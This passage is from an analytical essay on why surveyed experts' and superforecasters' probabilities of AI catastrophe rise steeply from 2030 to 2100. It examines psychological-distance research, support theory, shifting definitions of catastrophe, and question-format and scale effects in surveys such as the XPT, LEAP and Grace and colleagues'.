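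Like the older work on distance, these experiments used small samples. The first of Lermer and colleagues' studies had 93 participants in three groups, about 31 in each. Nobody has yet run a test like the multilab one on how abstract thinking affects probability estimates, so the true size of the effect is unknown. Experience with the first link suggests that it is smaller than these experiments found.

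Trautmann (2019), in *Distance from a distance*, reports a related failure. An earlier experiment had offered New Yorkers a choice between an 80% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $200. When they imagined the lottery running in New York, 17% took the long shot, compared with 40% when they imagined it running in Chicago. The researchers suggested that after thinking about a faraway place, people care less about the further "distance" of an unlikely prize. Trautmann's version had 174 Dutch students choose a savings product for themselves or advise an acquaintance in a distant town. Of those choosing for themselves, 28% picked the long shot, compared with 25% of those giving advice, a small and statistically insignificant difference in the opposite direction. The design wasn't identical, since advising someone differs from choosing for oneself. But Trautmann objects that the theory doesn't specify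 which design changes should matter, so a failed prediction never clearly counts against it.

Even if distance makes people think abstractly and abstract thinking lowers their probability estimates, the most straightforward prediction is that distant risks look less likely than near ones. That effect would lower AI risk estimates at longer horizons, so it can't explain why they rise so steeply.

The effect would also be small. Telling people to think abstractly instead of concretely shifted their questionnaire scores by 1.42. Moving activities from tomorrow to next year produced about 6% of that shift in the multilab replication and about 19% in Sánchez and colleagues' experiment. If we generously assume that a complete switch from concrete to abstract thinking would halve a probability estimate, and that smaller shifts have proportionally smaller effects, distance would reduce the estimate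 by 4% and 13%, respectively. An estimate of 5% would become 4.8% or 4.4%, a difference few survey respondents would bother with.

One objection to this calculation is that 2100 is much further away than next year. Whether that matters depends on how people experience distance in time. If they judge it by the number of years, the gap between 2030 and 2100 is 70 times the gap between now and next year. If they judge it by ratio, the gap between 2030 and 2100 is smaller than the gap between tomorrow and next year. Next year is 365 times as far off as tomorrow, while for someone answering in mid-2026 the end of 2100 is only about 16 times as far off as the end of 2030. The theory doesn't specify which measure is right, and Trautmann objects to this sort of vagueness.

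### Reasons a distant catastrophe might seem more likely

Other experiments suggest ways in which distance could push estimates up, or at least push the expected date of a disaster back.

Wakslak (2012), in *The where and when of likely and unlikely events*, argues that people expect unlikely things to happen far away and likely things to happen nearby. In one experiment, 28 students on the US East Coast read that 85% of household cats have one protein in their blood and 15% have another. Two friends, one living three miles away and the other 3,000, had tested their cats, and one cat had the common protein while the other had the rare one. Nothing in the story indicated which cat was which, but 71% of the students guessed that the cat with the rare protein lived 3,000 miles away. In another experiment, 39 students read about a player who gets one very common hand and one very rare hand during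 a ten-round poker night, and guessed the round in which each came up. They tended to put the rare hand later in the evening.

If the yearly rate of a rare event is constant, the event is no more likely in any given later year than in the first. Confusing "rare" with "late" is understandable, because the average wait for a rare event is long. At the yearly rate implied by the LEAP experts' estimates for 2100, roughly 0.07%, the average wait for an AI catastrophe would be about 1,500 years. Someone who made this mistake would put too little of the risk before 2030 and too much near the end of the century, so their curve would be too steep.

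Rarity alone can't be what makes the AI curve steep. The XPT does fit this idea in one respect, since the lowest estimates of AI risk tended to rise by the largest multiples. But if rarity were the cause, the superforecasters' curves should be steepest for the rarest dangers. They thought a natural catastrophe was far less likely than one caused by AI, yet their estimates for it rose much less steeply. People do know more about how often asteroids hit than about how often AI kills people, so perhaps they rely on the intuition only where there are no records.

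Distance also affects how confident people are. In a 1993 study, Thomas Gilovich, Margaret Kerr and Victoria Medvec found that people felt less confident of doing well on a task as it got closer. In 2006, Shiri Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope found that distance increased people's confidence in predictions that followed from a general theory, but not in predictions that depended on the details of the situation.

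This might matter for AI because arguments about AI risk often rest on a general theory. A worried forecaster may reason that a more intelligent species tends to displace a less intelligent one. For 2030, the forecaster can see practical obstacles, because a particular system would need the access and the means to kill 800 million people. For 2100, the obstacles are harder to picture, and the general argument may feel more convincing. But skeptics have general theories too, such as that the world changes slowly and people adapt. Greater confidence in those theories would keep skeptics' long-range estimates low.

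If distance makes people more confident in their own theories, then worried and unworried forecasters should disagree more about 2100 than about 2030. Karger and colleagues found that the most worried XPT participants gave extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, which seems to support this. Whether disagreement grows, however, depends on how it is measured. The gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' medians for catastrophe grows from a third of a percentage point in 2030 to ten points in 2100, but the ratio between the medians falls from 35 to less than six. Expected AI progress could also explain the wider gap in percentage points.

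Researchers have also varied the unit of time. In an experiment by Sucharita Chandran and Geeta Menon, which Lermer and colleagues summarise, people judged a risk as more likely and more threatening when it was described by what happens "every day" than by what happens every year. This fits construal-level theory, since a day feels closer and more concrete. Carissa Bonner and Ben Newell later gave people actual numbers of deaths and found the opposite. People judged a large number of deaths per year as riskier than the equivalent small number per day, presumably because the size of the number impressed them more than the length of the period.

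Either effect could matter to someone writing a news report about AI risk, but neither helps much to explain the survey figures. "Every day" and "every year" describe the same present danger in different units, while survey questions about 2030 and 2100 both use probabilities but cover different periods.

### "By 2100" includes next year

The same difference between the experiments and the surveys affects nearly all of the evidence on distance. In the experiments, one group thinks about an event happening soon and another thinks about it happening much later. The people thinking about next year have no reason to think about tomorrow as well. A question about AI risk by 2100, by contrast, is cumulative, so it also covers the years before 2030.

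This changes what construal-level theory predicts. Suppose a forecaster believes, in mid-2026, that the risk is 0.1% every year. Without distortion, their estimates should be 0.46% by the end of 2030 and 7.2% by the end of 2100, a 16-fold rise. Now suppose that psychological distance halves the risk they assign to each year after 2030. The 2100 estimate falls to 3.9%, which is still more than eight times the unchanged 2030 estimate.

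Even if experts strongly tended to see distant dangers as less likely, their risk estimates would still rise with the forecast horizon, but by less. To detect this tendency, a researcher would have to know how much the estimates should rise, and people disagree about that for AI.

This tendency could hide a belief that AI is getting more dangerous, as could adjusting too little for the length of the period. But halving the risk of the later years is a much larger distortion than one would expect from the experiments on distance.

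Some people may misread "by 2100", picturing the year 2100 itself and forgetting the decades before it. Distance would then affect the whole estimate, not only the part covering later decades. The XPT and LEAP made this misreading less likely by asking about all three dates together.

To be comparable to the experiments, survey questions would have to cover the risk in separate periods, such as from 2027 to 2031, and from 2090 to 2094 if nothing has happened before then. Readers can work out those risks only indirectly from the published medians.

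### Making a distant risk feel close

If distance distorts estimates of risk, removing some of that distance should change them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this with AI. The system asks people about their circumstances, then writes the opening of a story in which a policy problem disrupts their own life. They continue the story, and the system suggests the next few words whenever they pause. Participants accepted about 4,000 of 23,000 suggestions.

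The researchers tried the system on two topics. In the first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, one group wrote for about six minutes about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 participants, one group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, a second group read an ordinary expert-written story on the same topic, and a third used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

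Writing the personal story made the risk feel closer. It raised a measure of closeness by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites compared with reading the expert's story, and by 0.80 and 0.90 compared with writing about something irrelevant. These are large effects for a task that takes a few minutes, certainly compared with the effect of "next year" in the multilab replication.

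People's views on policy changed less consistently. Support for satellite cybersecurity rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story and by 0.67 compared with irrelevant writing. For science funding, the increases were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the second could easily be due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity.

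These results don't show whether the risks came to seem more *likely*, because neither the closeness questions nor the policy questions asked for the probability of a satellite attack or of funding cuts. The closeness questions included whether people could imagine the effects on their daily lives and whether the subject felt relevant to them. The policy questions covered importance, spending and voting. A person can feel strongly that a satellite attack would disrupt their daily life and still think it has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Greater support for prevention is reasonable in that case, because the harm looks worse even if the odds haven't changed.

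Some participants' comments suggest that a danger might feel closer without seeming more likely. The most common complaint about the satellite stories was that they weren't plausible, and one person found theirs "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others doubted that anybody waits 14 months for a specialist. Details make a story easier to picture, but readers can disbelieve any of them. Naming specific dangers can also raise probability estimates whether or not the dangers feel closer, so a future experiment that did ask about likelihood would need to separate the effect of closeness from the effect of reading a detailed example.

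The stories also worked much better on people who knew little about the subject. Compared with the expert's story, writing about science funding raised closeness by 0.55 standard deviations among participants less familiar with the subject and by 0.16 among the more familiar ones. It had almost no effect on the more familiar group's policy views. Somebody who has spent years thinking about AI catastrophe probably already has a fairly detailed picture of it.

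### From students to expert forecasters

Most participants in these experiments were students. In the multilab replication, their average age was under 22 and the median participant finished in less than eight minutes. LEAP's experts spent much longer on each of their first surveys, and XPT participants spent far longer still. A slight change in frame of mind should have less effect on someone who has looked up evidence, written an explanation and argued about it for months.

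Lermer and colleagues have the only direct evidence here on people who assess risks for a living. They repeated their study of causes of death with 85 risk managers at a reinsurance company, which insures other insurers. Managers who had named broader categories gave similar estimates to those who had named narrower ones. Both groups gave somewhat higher estimates than colleagues who had not done the task.

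Lermer and colleagues offer two explanations. The managers may have known the risks too well for a word game to affect them. Or the game may have backfired, since many said afterwards that they were puzzled to find it in a survey about risk, and puzzlement can make people think more concretely. If the second explanation is right, the study never tested how abstract thinking affects experts. With fewer than 30 people in each group, it could also have missed a moderate effect.

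The first explanation is more reassuring about expert surveys, but it may not apply to AI. The managers who skipped the task were already accurate about most of the very rare causes of death, presumably because they had learned the figures at work. No one has figures for AI catastrophe, so even experts have to rely on how they picture the future, and distance can affect their answers more.

The XPT superforecasters' estimates for natural dangers are probably a better guide than any of the experiments, because they involve the same people, dates and kind of question as the AI forecasts. Those estimates rose at least as fast as the extra years would explain, and in one case about twice as fast, whereas the simplest version of construal-level theory predicts that distance would make the later years seem safer.

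As an upper guess, suppose that distance or something else about long-range questions makes every year after 2030 seem twice as dangerous, for AI as well as for asteroids. The XPT superforecasters put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%. If the true yearly risk were constant, this doubling would raise their estimate for 2100 to 0.18%, but they gave 2.13%. The AI experts put the risk by 2030 at 0.35%. Their estimate for 2100 would be 3.3% at a constant rate and about 6% with the doubling, but they gave 12%. A distortion of that size could account for about a third of the AI experts' increase beyond what the extra years explain, and less than a tenth of the superforecasters'.

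## Vague events and changing definitions

A longer forecast horizon can also change which events a forecaster has in mind. Someone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 can go through the ways it might happen, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus or an AI system getting control of weapons. They know roughly what today's systems can do, so they can rule out most of these routes one by one. They can't do that for 2100, because many of the machines, weapons and institutions that would matter don't exist yet. They may therefore raise their estimate to account for routes that nobody has named.

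Forecasters may read the question more loosely at longer horizons. For 2030, "caused by AI" probably suggests a disaster in which an AI system is the main cause. By 2100, AI may be running power grids, armies and laboratories, so the same words could cover almost any war or epidemic. "Disempowerment", which some surveys count alongside extinction, is even vaguer, since it could mean that a hostile system seizes power everywhere or that people gradually let machines make most decisions. A forecaster who pictures a seizure of power for 2030 but accepts gradual dependence for 2100 has answered two different questions, which partly explains the higher number for 2100.

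Both habits would make the curve steeper. But psychologists have found that people tend to give unnamed possibilities too little weight, which would make it flatter.

### How a description changes a probability

The best-known account of this tendency is support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler presented in *Support Theory* (1994). In ordinary probability theory, an event has one probability however anyone describes it. In support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The probability someone gives to A, when the alternative is B, is

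P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s is the support for each description. Unpacking a description, or listing the specific ways the event could happen, generally raises its support. It reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the ones they had already considered more vivid.

Suppose "AI catastrophe by 2100" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe by 2100" has a support of 19. The forecaster answers 1/20, or 5%. If a list of routes to catastrophe doubles the support for it, the answer rises to 2/21, or 9.5%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. If a list of ways a catastrophe could fail to happen then doubles the support for the alternative, again without adding new information, the answer returns to 5%.

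In one experiment, people put the chance that an American's death was due to natural causes at 58%. Others estimated the chances of cancer, heart attack and "other natural causes" separately, and their answers added up to 73%, although the three categories together cover the same deaths.

Experts make this mistake too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 doctors at Stanford a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis and two other conditions, which the short list included under "none of the above". Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while those with the long list gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%.

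Another of their experiments is closer to the AI surveys, because it divided up time. They asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated one of four outcomes:

- He dies during this stay in hospital: 14%
- He leaves hospital but dies within a year: 26%
- He lives between one and ten years: 55%
- He lives more than ten years: 69%

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the doctors' average answers add up to 164%. Naming a period was enough to make them overestimate its probability. If people make the same mistake with AI, separate groups asked about 2026–2030, 2031–2050 and 2051–2100 would probably give risks that add up to more than another group's estimate for 2026–2100. The AI surveys limit this problem because each person gives cumulative figures.

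Doctors may have taken the question as a hint that the outcome it mentioned was likely, but Redelmeier and colleagues think this can explain only part of the effect, since the doctors in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. They also asked separate groups of medical students about only two outcomes, whether the man would survive his hospital stay or die during it. The groups' answers added up to 99%, so being asked about an outcome didn't by itself make it seem more likely.

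*From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reports that unpacking also raised people's estimates of the carbon dioxide emissions from travel. But in some experiments, listing typical examples made no difference and listing unusual ones lowered the estimate, apparently because people thought of the whole category in terms of the unusual examples. A survey that illustrated "AI catastrophe" with far-fetched stories could therefore get lower estimates than one with no stories.

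A higher estimate after unpacking isn't necessarily a better one. In *Bigger Not Better*, Peetz, Buehler and colleagues asked students to predict their spending and later checked what they had spent. For a whole week, students who gave only a total predicted about a third too little, while those who listed their expenses first were nearly right on average. For a weekend, students predicted about 49% too much with a list and 19% too little without one. The lists weren't very accurate, since students went on to buy only about half the items on the weekly ones. Listing raised predictions in both cases, which helped only where they had been much too low. It is unclear whether unpacking would improve estimates of AI catastrophe, because nobody knows whether they are too low.

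### Does detail matter more for distant events?

The size of the unpacking effect matters less for the shape of the risk curve than whether the effect grows with the forecast horizon. In experiments reported in 2008, Baler Bilgin and Lyle Brenner found that unpacking changes people's probability estimates more for events in the distant future than for near ones. They drew on construal-level theory, which holds that people picture near events in detail and distant events abstractly. If so, people have already done some of the unpacking for near events, and a list adds much less than it does for distant ones.

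This implies that vagueness makes the AI curve too flat. The XPT and LEAP define a catastrophe by its death toll, so forecasters have to think of most of the ways it could happen themselves. If Bilgin and Brenner are right, forecasters will miss more of these routes for 2100 than for 2030. For example, a forecaster with a full list of routes might answer 0.3% by 2030 and 8% by 2100, a 27-fold rise. Without the list, the same forecaster might overlook routes that account for a fifth of the 2030 estimate and two-fifths of the 2100 estimate, and so answer 0.24% and 4.8%, a 20-fold rise.

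Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* reports evidence for the opposite pattern, from five studies of how long people think a task will take them. Listing the steps made people predict longer times, but the effect was weaker for tasks in the distant future. Moher also explains this with construal-level theory, arguing that people who think abstractly about a distant task don't take in the separate steps, so a list of them has little effect. In the example above, this pattern would mean cutting the near estimate by two-fifths and the far one by a fifth, to 0.18% and 6.4%, a 36-fold rise.

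A theory that can explain both results doesn't help much in choosing between them. Bilgin and Brenner's experiments are more relevant because they dealt with probabilities, while Moher's dealt with durations. But both depend on the idea that distance makes people think abstractly, and Calderon and colleagues found hardly any such effect in their much larger test. A cumulative question also covers the near years, for which people can supply details, so any extra loss at long range would apply to only part of the 2100 estimate. The effect on the AI curve is probably small, and slightly more likely to flatten the curve than to steepen it.

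The XPT is another reason to doubt that overlooking routes to catastrophe affects experts' estimates much. Its participants spent months arguing about how a catastrophe might happen, about as thorough an unpacking as any survey is likely to get, and their estimates barely changed. Perhaps they had thought of most of the routes before they joined.

### Different catastrophes by the same date

Surveys of AI risk often use similar words for different events. This changes the estimates far more than describing the same event in different ways, which is the subject of support theory.

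*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The MIT-led study surveyed 272 AI experts in 37 countries over three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, such as cyberattacks and weapons, loss of privacy, and rising inequality. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected it to be over the next five years.

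The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at or above 5%.

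The Delphi study's broad definition of "catastrophic" helps explain why these figures look irreconcilable with LEAP's median of 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. In the study, the word meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The definition covered ten areas of harm, and reaching the top level in one of them could be enough. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page on the same study, leads with the 18 risks, and a reader who knows the XPT could easily take "catastrophic" to mean hundreds of millions of deaths.

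The LEAP experts' 62% by 2050 was for a much smaller event, one that needs only 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that, if such an event happens, experts give even odds that it comes by 2035 and a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 15%, so that is roughly their estimate for 2031. (The Institute's wording leaves some doubt about whether the one in four assumes that the event happens. If it doesn't, the estimate for 2031 is 25%.)

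| | Deaths needed | Or financial loss | Or other harm | Period ends | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, AI catastrophe | More than 10% of people alive (about 800 million) | – | – | 2030 | 0.3% (median) |
| LEAP, smaller harm event | At least 50 | $100 billion | – | 2031 | About 15% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, each of 24 risks | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | Civilisation-scale intangible harm | September 2030 | More than 10% for 18 risks (mean) |

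The two LEAP rows are the cleanest comparison because the same panel answered both questions in the same survey. Changing the definition raises the estimate about 50-fold at nearly the same date, while moving the date from 2030 to 2100 with the same definition of catastrophe raises it only 17-fold. Anyone who compares a short-range estimate from one survey with a long-range estimate from another could easily mistake the effect of a different definition for an effect of time.

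The last two rows are harder to reconcile. LEAP's smaller event requires the same financial loss as the Delphi study's catastrophe, but its death threshold is 20,000 times lower. On the Delphi study's own scale, an event with 50 deaths would rank as "substantial", two levels below catastrophic. LEAP's event should therefore be more likely, unless intangible harms account for most of the difference. Yet the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a single category of risk, more than LEAP's experts gave to all AI-driven events combined.

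Several differences could explain this. The LEAP question concerned a single event, whereas the Delphi experts judged how much harm a risk would do over five years, which could build up gradually, as inequality usually does. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high estimates can raise. If eight experts say 10% and two say 70%, the median is 10% but the mean is 22%. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom put themselves forward, and asked them to rate only the areas they knew, which may be the ones that worry them most. Support theory suggests another reason, since it predicts that people judge an event more likely when its description spells out more possibilities. The description of dangerous capabilities lists deception, weapons development, persuasion, cyber-offence and several other abilities, while LEAP's description of its smaller event is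 short.

The 24 risks shouldn't be added up, because they overlap. An engineered epidemic, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Eighteen risks at 10% and six at 5% sum to 210%, but this isn't the error the Tel Aviv doctors made, because their four outcomes excluded one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5% if they all happened together, or about 89% if they were independent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

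The exact thresholds also affect the estimates. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. At the old threshold, experts should have rated a catastrophe from those risks as nearly certain. Saeri and colleagues also concede that the thresholds may not be equally severe across areas of harm, since permanent authoritarian rule might be as bad as 100 million deaths rather than one million.

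### Do forecasters loosen the definition for later dates?

If changing the definition can raise an estimate fiftyfold, loosening it even slightly for later dates could make estimates rise steeply with the forecast horizon. LEAP's two questions allow a rough check. If its experts kept to the strict death toll for 2030 but drifted towards "some serious AI disaster" for 2050, their yearly rate for catastrophe would move closer to their yearly rate for the smaller event.

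The smaller event's medians imply a rate of about 3.0% a year up to the end of 2031 and 4.2% a year from then until 2050. For catastrophe, the rates are 0.065% a year up to 2030 and 0.086% from 2031 to 2050. The ratio between the two events' rates is therefore about 46 in the first period and 49 in the second, so the rates aren't getting relatively closer. This depends on 15% being the right estimate for the smaller event by 2031. If it should be 25%, the ratio falls from about 79 in the first period to 42 in the second, which would allow for some drift.

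The forecasters' reasons also suggest that they treated the two as different kinds of event. For the smaller one, they most often mentioned cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, all routes that people can describe today. In discussing catastrophe, they were aware of the threshold of 10% of humanity, and much of their disagreement was over whether anything would reach it.

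"Caused by AI" has no numerical threshold, so experts could more easily read it loosely. But even if they counted every catastrophe as caused by AI, the LEAP experts' 2100 estimate would only double, because their median for a catastrophe from any cause is twice their median for AI alone. If they had been reading the phrase more loosely for later decades, AI's share of the total should have grown, but it barely changes, from 48% by 2050 to 50% by 2100. Some panellists also rejected the idea that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial, separate risks.

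These checks apply only to LEAP, whose medians rise barely faster than the number of years. The XPT curves are steeper, so there is more to explain. XPT superforecasters put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. If they thought AI would cause a third of the nuclear catastrophes after 2050, and counted those as both nuclear and AI catastrophes, that would account for about 0.7 percentage points of their 2.13% AI risk by 2100. The rest would still be about 140 times their AI estimate for 2030.

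### When the wording moves the date

Wording can also affect the curve indirectly, by changing forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, for example, the forecast date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labor.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The date forecast for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task. Perhaps "every task" suggests an abstract measure of ability, whereas "every occupation" makes people think of how hard it would be to replace surgeons, priests and plumbers. If so, the more concrete wording made a very ambitious goal seem further away.

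If a forecaster expects the danger to begin with such machines, their risk estimate could therefore rise steeply or fairly modestly between 2030 and 2100, depending on which phrase they had in mind.

LEAP had a different problem with its scenarios for AI progress. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid-progress scenario, but the Forecasting Research Institute presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out the mistake, and the Institute has since corrected its description.

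The probability an expert gives to rapid progress can differ a lot from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". An expert might see a 40% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they expect half the panel to choose "rapid" and the other half to choose a slower scenario. If it doesn't, they expect 5% to choose "rapid" anyway. Their answer should be 40% × 50% + 60% × 5%, or 23%. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, and that 23% of the panel will still choose "rapid", should give the same answer.

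This affects how well LEAP's risk estimates fit together. If the published figures are treated as probabilities, the implied risk by 2100 in the middle scenario falls between the other two, as expected. But if the true probabilities were 40% for rapid, 40% for the middle and 20% for slow, the implied risk in the middle scenario would be only 1.5%, below the 2% for slow progress. The experts would then seem to think moderate progress is safer than slow progress, which is hard to believe. The criticism doesn't undermine their estimates within each scenario, since for those they were asked to suppose that the scenario happens.

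### The case for leaving room for the unknown

A forecaster may be right to give more probability to unnamed routes to catastrophe by 2100 than by 2030. Someone in 1920 estimating the chance of a man-made catastrophe by 2000 could not have listed a war with thousands of hydrogen bombs, so an estimate based only on the weapons of 1920 would have left out the main danger. A good forecast would have left room for inventions nobody had thought of, and much more room for 2000 than for 1925.

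New routes to catastrophe can make the curve steep even if the definitions are clear and the danger added each year is too small to notice. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe starts at 0.065% a year in mid-2026, and newly invented routes add 0.002 percentage points to that yearly rate every year. The cumulative risk is then about 0.32% by the end of 2030 and 9.9% by the end of 2100, roughly 31 times as high. The XPT's AI experts gave a 34-fold rise. Nobody has measured how fast new routes appear, so the match isn't evidence that the experts had this in mind.

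Some routes are also hard to name because they have no single cause. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how AI could lead to a series of smaller harms, such as disinformation and more concentrated wealth and power, that make one another worse until together they cause or amount to a catastrophe. A forecaster who checks each harm separately might dismiss them all. Such a crisis could take a long time to build, which is a good reason for a higher long-range estimate. However, it counts in the XPT and LEAP only if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The possibility that AI might slowly ruin democracy is a real danger, but it does not by itself justify a higher 2100 figure in these forecasts.

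## Answer scales, question formats and the pull of familiar numbers

Two surveys can describe the same event in the same words and still get different risk curves. One might ask for a probability and the other for a year, or one might take answers as percentages and the other as odds. Respondents might also see one date or three. These differences shouldn't affect people who already have a definite number in mind, but few people have one for AI catastrophe. Most have to work out an answer while looking at the form, which can influence the answer they give.

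### Asking for a probability or for a year

The best evidence on formats comes from surveys about when machines will outperform humans. In the fixed-years format, respondents estimate how likely the event is by each of several given years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they estimate the year by which the event reaches each of several given probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%. Answers in both formats are points on the same curve of probability over time, and Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) call the formats logically equivalent in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Yet the format affected the answers to every prediction question in their 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, as it had in their pilot studies.

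In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the fixed-probabilities format produced timelines 57% shorter than the other format did (about 21 years instead of 50, for example). In an analysis that also included the surveyed researchers' backgrounds, question format was the only significant predictor of timeline length.

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues found a similar gap. Researchers who got the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 34 years, while those who got the fixed-probabilities format gave the same chance within 17 years. The organisers assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the survey's combined forecast since 2022, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

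Suppose a researcher, Dana, answers both formats a few months apart. Asked about fixed years, she gives a 10% chance that such machines arrive within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 60% within 50. Asked about fixed probabilities, she says the chance reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. She also thinks there is a 10% risk of catastrophe if they arrive. The table shows what each set of answers implies, using a straight line between 5 and 20 years to fill in the missing value.

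| Period | Arrival chance, fixed years | Risk | Arrival chance, fixed probabilities | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 1% | 23% | 2.3% |
| 20 years | 30% | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 50 years | 60% | 6% | 90% | 9% |

Dana's estimated risk rises sixfold between 10 and 50 years on one curve and about fourfold on the other. She can't believe both, but she may not have a settled belief she could use to decide which to correct.

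It isn't clear why the two formats produce different answers. Someone asked for the years when an event reaches a 10%, 50% and 90% chance may assume that it must eventually become nearly certain, and the form has no obvious place to say that it may never happen. When the form instead gives three years and asks for probabilities, the same person can express that doubt by giving low probabilities for all three. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

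There is some evidence that forms with fixed probabilities are better for identifying good forecasters. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the value of the dollar in roubles over several surveys. People's accuracy in the first survey correlated at 0.58 with their accuracy in the fifth when the form fixed the probabilities, but only at 0.26 when it fixed the values. These correlations show how consistent people's accuracy was, not whether their forecasts were better. Zhu and colleagues also had to score the formats differently, and some participants clearly misunderstood the fixed-probabilities form, entering numbers that fell when they should have risen.

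The XPT and LEAP both asked for the probability of catastrophe by fixed years. Asking instead for the years by which the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90% would not work for someone who puts the whole century's risk at 5%, because their estimate never reaches even 10% in that time. LEAP avoided this problem in its question about artificial general intelligence by first asking for the chance that it arrives before 2100, then for the years by which its arrival would be 25%, 50% and 75% likely if it does.

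LEAP asked for years to measure timelines but for probabilities by fixed years to measure risk, so comparing the two mixes question formats. If asking for years halves the expected wait, as in the 2023 survey, a fixed-years question would have moved the year by which experts see a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence from 2039 to about 2052. Their overall chance of its arrival by 2050 would then be a little under 20%, not 40%. With a risk of about 6% given arrival, that implies a 1.2% risk of catastrophe by 2050, compared with 2.5% under the original timelines. The experts' own estimate is 2%, so the question format alone can determine whether it looks slightly too high or slightly too low for their timelines.

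The Institute could use the same two-step question for catastrophe. The LEAP medians imply that, if an AI catastrophe happens this century, there is a 25% chance that it comes by about 2041 and a 50% chance by about 2058. If the panellists had to name those years directly, and the format again halved the wait, they would say something like 2034 and 2042. Their risk curve would then show much more of the risk in the next two decades, even though their views about AI had not changed.

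### Percentages and "1 in X"

*Forecasting Existential Risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on the XPT, reports a far larger effect. Alongside the tournament, the Institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%, close to the experts' 6% and higher than the superforecasters' 1%.

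In a follow-up survey, the Institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction by 2100. The median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

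Hardly anyone could have learned enough between the two surveys to justify such a change. More likely, most people had only a general sense that extinction is very unlikely, and picked a number that looked very small on the form. A figure of 5% looks low on a percentage scale but absurdly high next to the examples of lightning and the presidency. Participants may have had a steadier idea of how dangers compare, since the median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second.

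The follow-up changed both the scale and the examples. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three experiments that help to separate their effects. People estimated the likelihood of unlikely hazards on scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the size of their estimates. Showing people the odds of other risks for comparison did not reduce that effect, but it tended to lower gross overestimates of rare events. The scale and the examples therefore probably both contributed to the fall in the Institute's survey.

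Neither the "1 in X" scale nor the percentage scale is clearly better for very small risks. People who write "1 in X" can add three zeros to X without much sense of how far they have lowered their estimate. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may even take 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number. Percentages below 1% need decimals, and the same guide suggests that a count of expected cases, such as 3 in every 10,000, may work better.

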